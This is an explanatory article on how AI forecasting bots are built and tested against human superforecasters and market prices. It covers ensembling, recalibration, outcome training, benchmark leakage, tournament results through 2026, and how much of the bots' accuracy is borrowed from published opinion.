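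If two runs give 60% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. If the scatter between runs is random, averaging five runs removes 80% of this variance and averaging ten removes 90%, so the first few runs provide most of the benefit. Alur and colleagues measured a score of 0.1182 for a single run, 0.1140 for the average of ten runs and 0.1138 for their median.

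Running the same model repeatedly doesn't remove a mistake that every run makes, so many developers combine different models, hoping that their mistakes will differ. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot of spring 2026, includes Grok because its errors overlap less with those of the other models. In tests by Liptay and colleagues, the averaged forecast of four agents scored 0.125, while the best single agent scored 0.130.

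Some systems have another model produce the final forecast. Cassi's system uses one to analyse the other models' reasoning. Alur and colleagues found that a model that read ten forecasts and then wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. When they had the model look for disagreements, run new searches to settle them and change the average only when it was highly confident, the score improved to 0.1125.

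Pooling a few good bots from different makers improves accuracy, but adding many more reduces it. Metaculus took the median forecast of its top bots and scored it head-to-head against the Pros. The top bot alone scored −4.5. Pools of two to ten bots all scored about −2, too close to tell which size is best. Beyond ten, the results got worse until the pool reached about 50 bots, then levelled off. A weak bot adds more error than its independence removes, so a pool of the best ten beats a pool of all 173.

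### Recalibration and caps

The combined forecast may still be too cautious or too bold. Developers usually correct this with Platt scaling, which stretches or shrinks the forecast on the scale of log odds:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the original forecast and *q* the corrected one. A value of *a* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 pulls them towards it. The Good Judgment Project pushed its crowd's average forecasts away from 50% in this way. Many versions also add a constant to correct a general lean towards Yes or No.

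Alur and colleagues set *a* to √3 (about 1.73), a value that earlier researchers had proposed. Suppose the combined forecast is 70%. The odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.847. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.468, which corresponds to odds of 4.34 and a probability of 81%. The Brier score then improves from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens and worsens from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if events that the system rates at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. In the Nigerian case, it would have raised Opus's forecast from 72% to 84%, making it less accurate.

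The correction improved Alur and colleagues' Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than they got from averaging ten runs. They think models' forecasts are too close to 50% because developers train the models to give answers that human raters like. Metaculus found that recalibrating bots' forecasts from early 2025 improved the score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. But Murphy found no significant gain in 2026, and several bot makers who tried pushing their forecasts towards 0% or 100% that spring stopped doing it.

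Newer models may need less correction. Liptay and colleagues split each agent's Brier score into parts and found that the penalty for poor calibration was 0.005 for Opus 4.6, 0.010 for GPT-5.4 and 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a perfect correction could remove no more than that, so fixing *a* at √3 might do more harm than good. Estimating *a* from the system's own recent record is safer.

The last step in many bots is a cap, which stops the forecast from going above, say, 97% or below 3%. This limits the heavy penalty for confident errors under logarithmic scoring. Capping forecasts of 99.9% at 97% improves the average score if such forecasts are wrong more than about 0.9% of the time. A bot that sometimes misreads a question's rules can easily be wrong that often.

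### What separates good bots from bad ones

Metaculus surveys bot makers after each tournament and compares their answers with their results. In fall 2025, 39 makers responded, 29 of whom had won prizes. In spring 2026, Metaculus calculated correlations for 42 bots that had answered at least 100 questions.

| Practice | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
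| Capping forecasts | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Few of these links lasted from one season to the next. Metaculus tested 33 practices in the spring, so one or two would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Four did, including web scraping and checking similar questions or markets, but none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The groups also differed, since two of the fall figures cover only winners. The surveys are useful for finding ideas to test, but controlled experiments like those of Alur and colleagues are much better evidence that a step works.

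Accounts by bot makers suggest that extra steps often hurt. One maker finished 20th in the fall with a simple bot that used two search services and three model calls. For the spring, this maker had the bot adjust its forecasts away from 50%, blend them with crowd forecasts, and skip questions when research was thin. It fell to about 63rd. Another maker started by giving the model 13 roles, such as proponent, opponent and analyst, but got better results from two models and a fixed average. Neither maker tested one change at a time, and the competition was also getting stronger.

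### Typical failures

Many of the errors that lose bots the most points have little to do with judgment. One maker reported that their bot lost nearly twice as many points on its worst question as on the next worst because it failed to treat a question about something happening "before" a date as covering only the future. Bots also treat questions that are still open as settled and submit forecasts near 0% or 100%. On numeric questions they mix up units, for example by answering in thousands when the question is in millions. The bot nostreambot lost 80 points to a single unit error and about 150 by missing ten questions. The winner of the spring 2026 tournament finished the season only about 150 points ahead of second place.

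A bot can also run out of money. One bot maker added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions. The bot then answered 50% to everything without any warning.

Outdated knowledge reduces a forecaster's accuracy more gradually. Wilson and Bash reported that a Metaculus bot running OpenAI's GPT-4o came 4th in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th and 44th (second to last) in the next two quarters. Competition from better models explains some of that fall. But a model's knowledge also goes out of date, and news searches only partly correct this because the model may fail to identify which of its assumptions have changed.

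Errors of judgment are harder to identify, because a good forecast can still turn out badly. Liptay and colleagues had experienced forecasters review 130 of Opus's worst results, and the reviewers found serious reasoning errors in only 24. In some cases the model showed that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then also lowered its probability for a milder one. In others it made a good forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one. The errors about the world mostly concerned whether leaders would do what they had announced. One bot maker had tried to prevent such errors by instructing the model to trust politicians' actions more than their public statements.

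### Training on outcomes

All the methods so far leave the language model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to forecast by rewarding it for accuracy on resolved questions. Waiting for new events would take too long, but developers can use events that happened after the model's training text ends, since that text doesn't include the outcomes.

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-reward outputs more likely. The reward can be the Brier score with its sign reversed, so smaller errors get higher rewards. Suppose a model makes three attempts at a question, giving 60%, 75% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.16, −0.06 and −0.01, which average −0.08. A common method makes the reasoning behind the 75% and 90% attempts more likely, because their rewards are above average, and the reasoning behind the 60% attempt less likely.

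If 60% was the best possible forecast, the training has adjusted the model in the wrong direction. Because the Brier score is proper, such errors tend to cancel out, but only over a very large number of questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on questions from a prediction market. It matched or beat o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time, and its calibration improved greatly. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the training covered more than 110,000 resolved events. However, the model received its news in advance, so it learned to weigh evidence but not to look for it.

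Prediction markets have a limited number of questions, so the developers of OpenForecaster had language models write new ones from news articles. *Curating the Future* reports that training on the raw questions made the model worse, and that the questions became useful only after careful filtering. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a similar process. One model proposes three questions per article, and another helps check them and choose at most one. Further filters remove duplicates and questions that give away the answer. The result was 52,183 training questions from five news outlets, each with evidence from at least a month before the outcome.

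*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that an early version of OpenForecaster, with 8 billion parameters, forecast about as well as gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model roughly 15 times its size. Training also made its forecasts more consistent in most ways. According to *OpenForecaster*, the developers' own account, violations of the rules for the probability of two events both happening fell by 75% on one measure. But violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% rose by 46%.

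The forecasting company Mantic applied the same idea to gpt-oss-120b. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the company explains that the best tournament systems had until then combined an off-the-shelf model with a good search process. Training raised the model's score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 from 38.6 to 45.8, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. On this scale, spreading the probability evenly earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Mantic's best combination on these past questions used the trained model with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, partly because its errors differed from theirs. In these studies, outcome training brought smaller models close to leading ones but did not clearly move them past the best models available at the time.

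### The leading systems of 2026

The best systems are now commercial, and their makers publish little about them. Torchcast, which had the top three entries on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in summer 2026, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it uses several agents and both commercial models and models it trained itself. FutureSearch, which was leading Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament partway through the season, keeps its system's internals private.

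Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch have disclosed somewhat more about their system, which gave 30% in the Nigerian case. They list five methods that improve accuracy: averaging repeated runs, supplying forecasts on related questions, recalibrating, first asking the question with a longer time frame, and correcting for biases in the written reasoning. The system scored 0.119 and cost $1.68 per question, while Opus alone scored 0.130 and cost $0.55.

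FutureSearch's testing method may matter as much as any one step in its forecaster. According to the company's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), it runs every change on 1,907 resolved questions, using a search engine that returns only pages from before a cutoff date, and compares the old and new versions question by question. A full run costs about $2,000 and takes hours, whereas a live tournament takes months and has too few questions to detect a gain of 0.01.

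These tests show that a scaffold has to suit its model. When FutureSearch moved GPT-5.5 from its own scaffold to the model developer's agent software, the score improved by 0.009, at about four times the cost. The same change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort. At maximum effort, it worsened Opus's score, almost entirely on questions about events 60 days away rather than 30.

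## How AI systems are tested against the best humans, and how they do

FutureSearch's trial runs on resolved questions are backtests, in which the developers try to hide the known outcomes from the model. In a live test, forecasters answer before anyone knows what will happen. Backtests are faster, but live tests are much more trustworthy for comparing AI with people.

### Leakage in backtests

Researchers call it leakage when information about an outcome reaches a model through its training text, its searches or the choice of questions.

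Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training text, but later rounds of training may add newer material, so the date can be wrong. A model that has read about an election result can recall it instead of forecasting it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether telling models to ignore everything they know after a certain date solves this problem. Models given this instruction did not forecast like models that had never read about the events, even when their written reasoning didn't mention later news, so checking the reasoning for signs of leakage is not enough.

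Searches can leak information from after the cutoff even with a date filter. A news site may publish an article before the cutoff and update it afterwards. The order of the results can also hint at the outcome, because search engines favour pages that many people have since found important. If an obscure candidate's old campaign page comes up first, that candidate may well have gone on to win.

A model can infer the answer to a question solely from its inclusion in the test, as Paleka and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects settled questions, including whether a certain president will leave office before 2030. If the president were still in office, the question would still be open, so the answer must be Yes. Researchers can prevent this by including only questions whose deadlines have passed.

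A little leakage can change the result of a comparison. If a crowd has a Brier score of 0.10 and an AI system would score 0.12 without leakage, the crowd is better. But if the system learns the outcome of one question in six and scores zero on those, its average falls to 0.10 and the two look equal.

The best-known dispute of this kind began in September 2024, when Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety presented a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. They reported that, in a backtest, it did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. They called the bot superhuman because they considered crowds mostly superhuman. Critics pointed out that GPT-4o had information about some events after the date that Phan and colleagues had taken as its cutoff. Danny Halawi, who had led the work on the 2024 forecasting system that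 used one round of searches, tried the bot on newer questions and reported that it did clearly worse than the crowd.

A live test from the same months also makes it hard to believe that Phan and colleagues' bot was superhuman. In the third quarter of 2024, a team of the ten best bots in a Metaculus tournament lost to a team of Pro forecasters by 11.3 head-to-head points per question. This was not a direct test of their bot, but it would be surprising if one simple system had been superhuman when the ten best bots in the tournament lost.

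### How many questions a comparison needs

Live tests prevent this kind of leakage but produce few results. The Metaculus tournaments, now called FutureEval, compare the two teams of ten on only about 100 questions per season. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in spring 2026 the bot team averaged −1.25 against the Pros, where zero means equal performance. The 95% confidence interval was −4.87 to 2.37, which is compatible with a modest Pro lead, a small bot lead or no difference.

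The score's standard deviation across questions was about 18 points, more than 14 times the gap that Metaculus was trying to measure. This can be calculated from the width of the interval. Half the width is 3.62 points, which for 99 questions is about 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error was 1.82 points. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, so the standard deviation was 1.82 × √99.

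Suppose that the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points. Researchers often plan for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Such a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of finding a real gap of the expected size. For this, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 for the 5% test and 0.84 for the power. Solving for the number of questions gives

number of questions = (2.8 × spread / gap)² = (2.8 × 18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650

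At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, this would take more than five years, and by then nobody would be using the same bots. It would take longer if several questions depended on the same war or election, because those questions would provide less independent evidence.

Large gaps can be confirmed with far fewer questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03 on 93 questions, with a spread of about 42 points. By the same formula, 35 questions would have been enough to confirm that gap. Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001 for that season, meaning luck alone would almost never produce such a lead between equal teams.

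It also matters why a result isn't statistically significant. In the last quarter of 2024, the interval for the bot team's score was −18.8 to 1.0, which included zero but also a very large Pro lead, so the result didn't show that the teams were close. The spring 2026 interval also includes zero, but its lower end is −4.87. A score of −4.87 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the Pros did, compared with 18% less for a score of −20. The spring result is therefore decent evidence that the teams were close, although it can't establish which was better.

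### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on new questions every two weeks. Its market questions come from the public forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A program generates its dataset questions, such as the one about protests in Niger, from templates and data series. A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. A preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, usually includes the system after about ten days, once at least 225 of those questions have resolved.

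The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, so today's systems face different questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. As a simplified example, suppose the same reference forecasters scored 0.16 on the 2024 questions and 0.14 on a newer set. The newer questions then seem easier by 0.02, so a new system that scores 0.10 on them would get an adjusted score of 0.12 for comparison with the superforecasters.

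This kind of adjustment works only if the reference forecasters are equally good on both dates. If they are language models whose knowledge has gone out of date, their scores may worsen even though the questions are no harder. The adjustment would then overestimate the difficulty of the newer questions and score any new system that answered them too highly. Because of this problem, Metaculus ranks each model only on forecasts made within a year of its first.

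Comparing published figures from different months can also mislead. According to *The Copier Line*, the superforecasters' published index on ForecastBench fell by 4.7 points in four months even though their adjusted score had not changed since July 2024. The fall came from a change in the reference value that ForecastBench uses to convert scores into the index.

In 2024 the best language model on ForecastBench was about as accurate as the public and clearly less accurate than the superforecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler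 Cowen expected it to take one or two.

The superforecasters themselves were closer to Cowen's view. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their benchmark score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. At the time, the superforecasters still led the overall leaderboard. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the nearest AI system's score on market questions was almost 50% worse than theirs.

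AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity overall. It tested each against the assumption that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and reported these one-sided p-values:

| System's maker | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
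| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time by chance. For Google DeepMind's system the figure is 14%, which gives less reason to think it is as accurate as the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first in the table the institute posted with its announcement.

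AI did better when each type of question was scored separately. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, where until shortly before only one had. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they more often require judgment about one-off events, whereas a program can quickly look up data and calculate base rates.

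Matching the superforecasters does not necessarily mean beating the market price that ForecastBench supplies with each market question. None of the 527 forecasters in *The Copier Line* demonstrably beat that price.

### FutureEval

FutureEval collects new human forecasts every season. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus also gave the Pros about a third of the questions, chosen at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see these forecasts. They answered in the last hour and a half before each question closed, so the news available to them was at least as recent as what the Pros had.

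Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the Pros did not answer and picks the top ten for the bot team. The best of 173 scores on any set of questions is partly due to luck, so if Metaculus had used the same questions to pick the team and to compare it with the Pros, the bots would have looked better than they were.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a bot score of −0.26 and a two-sided p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points and the approximate interval in the last row of the table.

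| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The apparent decline in early 2025 may be partly due to a change in question types. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus then added numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros tended to have a larger lead.

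The improvement by spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, which is much too large to be luck. A change in the mix of questions can't explain it either, because the bots improved on every type. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, their score rose from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and from −23.2 to 3.5 on numeric ones. The spring set had very few multiple-choice and numeric questions, so the bots' small lead on numeric ones may not last.

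The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance. The summer average was closer to zero, but its standard error was larger, so it is weaker evidence that the teams were equal. Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives a combined score of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. A large Pro lead is unlikely on questions of this kind, but neither season gives any reason to think the bots are ahead.

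Individual Pros did better against individual bots than you would expect from the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. One likely reason is that the Pros could see one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast reflected some of what the others knew. The bots worked separately, so averaging their forecasts may have improved accuracy more than averaging the Pros' did.

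Metaculus ranks individual bots by total points, so missing questions can also lower a bot's rank. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions in spring and finished 15th. It would have been fifth by average score, though luck has more effect on an average from fewer questions. As in spring, adding weak bots made a team much worse. The combined forecast of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as bad as the top ten bots in 2024.

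Numeric questions need extra care because bots submit forecasts through a programming interface, while people set theirs by hand on a screen. When a quantity can only be a whole number, such as aircraft deliveries, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers. On a question with a continuous scale, this raises their score without better forecasting. Metaculus now converts such questions to use separate whole-number answers. Its interface also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the permitted range. Bots therefore avoid the penalty for their worst errors, although human forecasters cannot submit such forecasts either.

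### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and people compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about 50 or 60 questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Mantic's system came eighth out of 549 contestants in summer 2025 and was the first bot to reach the top ten. In spring 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, people took the first two places and an entry from the forecasting company Preseen came third.

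Rankings against the whole field exaggerate how well bots do, because many people answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own plain bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 contestants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

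Bots did even better in the summer 2026 Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes was first with 660.6 points and a human forecaster, benshindel, was second with 620.6. Bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he says such results are more like exhibition matches than a rigorous comparison.

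Part of the bots' advantage in the Cup comes from their ability to work continuously. The scoring rewards forecasting early and keeping a forecast in place throughout, which is easy for a program. Preseen's bot also read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. This kind of research improves forecasts, and a person could do it in principle, but few would spend a week on one question out of 50.

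With so few questions, luck strongly affects the rankings. Only two of the people and two of the bots in spring's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. A bot's first place in one Cup is therefore weaker evidence than the results of the two FutureEval seasons, in which Metaculus chose the teams beforehand and compared them on different questions.

### The dispute over the human baseline

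Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, rejects the claim of parity between AI and human forecasters on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the Forecasting Research Institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with one set of human forecasts from July 2024. The institute, which has no such commercial stake, accepts much of this objection and warns that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

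If the difficulty adjustment were perfect, the age of the human forecasts would not matter in itself, because the superforecasters had up-to-date news when they made them. But De Neufville reports that top human forecasters now use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so a new group of superforecasters might be more accurate than the 2024 group. The institute would have to decide whether to let the new group use AI. Allowing it would mean comparing AI with people who use AI, while forbidding it would take away tools the superforecasters normally rely on.

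Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in its own practice they discuss and revise them. Teamwork improved accuracy by roughly 10% in the Good Judgment Project. A similar gain would lower the superforecasters' adjusted score from 0.081 to about 0.073, which is a substantial difference given how close the best systems are to them.

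A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update raised the opposite objection, that comparing one language model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters is unfair because taking a median removes individual errors. This objection was reasonable for GPT-4.5 on its own, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment argues that many market questions are really about data. Its examples are whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Answering either is closer to extending a statistical series than to judging whether a government will sign a treaty. Two examples don't show how common such questions are, but the argument fits the spring FutureEval results, in which the bots did best on numeric questions.

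One superforecaster in the institute's survey noted that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. If 20 independent systems each had a 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would succeed. This is a good reason to distrust any single system's lead on market questions. Chance is a less convincing explanation for 17 submissions passing the superforecasters on dataset questions, although systems that answer the same questions can benefit from the same luck.

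FutureEval avoids several of these problems because its Pros are forecasting now, they discuss the questions, and Metaculus chooses the bots in advance. Good Judgment cited these tournaments to support its own case, repeating Metaculus' statement that the Pros had led in all of them "by a large margin." That statement covered the four seasons up to the middle of 2025. Metaculus published the near tie from spring 2026 later, in September, and the summer season also ended in a near tie.

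Good Judgment's other evidence concerns the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and cites a *Financial Times* backtest in which an AI system did about as well as the market. But the Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the comparison covers about a dozen decisions, far fewer than the number of questions in one FutureEval season. Good Judgment also reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, and acknowledges that this sample is small too.

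Another valid objection, which also applies to FutureEval, is that its questions resolve within a few months, while Good Judgment's clients often want forecasts about situations with little data and longer deadlines. The company has proposed a new contest, open to both people and AI, with questions from real decision makers, several time horizons and regular updates.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions and new dataset questions for autumn 2026. Alexander (2026) had recently talked to people at the institute, and wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. For ForecastBench, Alexander still cited the July announcement, which depends on the 2024 forecasts.

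## How much of the accuracy is borrowed from published opinion

People have usually published forecasts of an election or an interest rate before an AI system is tested on it. There may be a market price, polls, notes from bank analysts and news articles that quote all of them. A language model with a search tool can find and repeat these opinions, which would give it a Brier score about as good as theirs. Such a system would be useful, but its score would be weak evidence that it reasons well, and it might do much worse on questions that nobody else had forecast.

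### Weighting opinions

A model that has collected several opinions still has to turn them into one number. Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 60% chance, while the model's own reading of the news suggests 80%. If the market deserves a weight of 0.7 and the model's estimate 0.3, the weighted average in log odds is

0.7 × ln(0.60 / 0.40) + 0.3 × ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 0.284 + 0.416 = 0.70

This corresponds to a probability of about 67%. Averaging the probabilities directly would give 66%, so the choice of scale makes little difference here. It matters more when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. With equal weights, 50% and 99% average to 74.5% as probabilities but to 91% when averaged in log odds.

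The right weights depend on how much the sources have in common. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, and three analysts' reports each contain enough evidence on its own to justify 70%. If the evidence in each report is independent, the forecaster should multiply the three odds of 7 to 3, which gives about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If all three analysts relied on the same leaked memo, the forecast should be 70%, because there is only one piece of evidence.

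Most cases fall in between. For equally good sources whose errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, a standard formula gives the number of independent sources that *N* of them are worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, which justifies a forecast of about 78%.

In practice the forecaster has to guess the correlation from what they know about the sources. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. After the prediction market Kalshi listed the election in October, its price stayed close to Polymarket's because traders could see both and profit from any gap, so two matching prices were hardly better evidence than one. Nate Silver's poll-based model moved towards Donald Trump for two weeks and then moved back, while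 the markets and the other models did not. Silver had programmed it to adjust for a temporary rise in Kamala Harris's polls after her party's convention, so it lowered her chances when her polls stayed flat. A forecaster who took this movement as new evidence would have been relying on Silver's assumption.

Relying too heavily on a consensus can also make forecasts worse. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), language models forecast companies' earnings per share from their regulatory filings. Anchoring the models on the analysts' consensus raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41% to 60%, but moved the forecasts further from the earnings companies reported.

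Weighing opinions well is a skill that superforecasters also use, but it takes less understanding of the world than working out from the facts what a government or company will do.

### A test for added information

A forecaster adds information if someone who already knows the market price could forecast better by also looking at that forecaster's number. Researchers can test this by fitting an equation to a set of resolved questions:

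log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × (market's log odds) + *c* × (model's log odds)

A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the outcomes. If the price already reflects all the information in the model's forecast, *c* should be close to zero. If *c* differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the forecast contains information that the price lacks. A model can pass this test with a worse Brier score than the market's, as long as its forecasts tend to differ from the market price in the right direction.

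Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) applies the test to 25 rounds of ForecastBench, with about 371,000 forecasts by leading models from July 2024 to May 2026. Vaticinus Research is an independent group that also builds forecasting systems. The group found that *c* was too noisy to rank individual models. When it split each round's questions into random halves and ranked the models by *c* on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. One difficulty is that many forecasts are so close to the price that the equation cannot separate the contributions of the two.

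The group therefore measured how much the fit improves when the equation includes the model's forecast as well as the price. The measured improvement needs a correction, because an extra variable always fits some of the noise. With *N* questions, a useless forecast improves the fit by 1/(2*N*) on average, which is small for models that answered 250 questions but not for people who answered 28.

After the correction, the models added about 0.1 points per question on the scale of the head-to-head score, and newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters of July 2024 added about 9 points. On the 56 questions both groups answered, the superforecasters led by 8.7 points (95% interval 0.4 to 17.7).

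The comparison exaggerates the difference between people and AI in two ways. The superforecasters could search for news, but most of the models could not. The price also seems to be the one that ForecastBench recorded ten days before forecasts were due, so the superforecasters had up to ten days of later news. On these 56 questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.131 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.087, which puts the superforecasters ahead by 0.044. *The Copier Line* uses the price on the due date for almost the same questions, and the superforecasters' lead shrinks to 0.017. More than half of their apparent lead over the price may therefore have come from recent news.

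The finding about the models is more secure because it covers two years of rounds. It applies to language models with simple prompts and little or no search. Systems that do their own research added about 0.4 points on average, but almost nothing when their best round is excluded.

### What models do with a price they can see

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several models copied the prices that ForecastBench showed them. The model with the 0.994 correlation was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best on market questions at the time. It gave exactly the shown price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Copying a newer price would have been better, and a model with internet access could have looked one up.

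ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. *The Copier Line*, whose pseudonymous author has published the code, compares 2,916 pairs of these forecasts from 30 runs. Scores were better with the price in 29 of the runs. ForecastBench's index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better, and the last column converts the index back to a Brier score.

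| Forecaster on market questions | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Repeating the shown price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, the models did hardly better than guessing 50% every time. When given the price, they did much better, but still worse than if they had repeated it unchanged.

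Vaticinus Research studied similar pairs from 2024, covering 17 models. When shown the price, every model moved closer to it and had a better Brier score. The models added almost no information to the price whether or not they saw it, so showing it to them didn't suppress useful information they would otherwise have added.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined language models' forecasts with a market price, crowd forecast or statistical forecast. This improved the Brier score by 0.0015 if the models had not seen the outside forecast, but by only 0.0007 if they had. The models therefore added some information of their own, but less after seeing the outside forecast. A model's forecast is thus more useful for averaging with the market price if the model has not seen that price.

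Alur and colleagues tested their AIA Forecaster on 76 ForecastBench market questions, with and without search and with and without the market price. When they withheld the price, they also blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, where lower is better, so a system given the news but not the price did somewhat better, at 0.085. This was a backtest, and the researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, although removing the suspicious results barely changed the system's score on the wider benchmark. The system's accuracy also still includes some borrowed opinion, because blocking the markets' own websites doesn't block articles that quote odds, polls and analysts.

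### Scores against the market price

*The Copier Line* reports that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price and that 442 did significantly worse. Both results date from August 2026 and include a correction for running 527 tests.

This test uses the market price from the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price forecasters were shown, so a forecaster who merely repeated the shown price would tend to do worse than the market. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the shown price would have. Some of the other 69 may have added something of their own, or may just have looked up newer prices.

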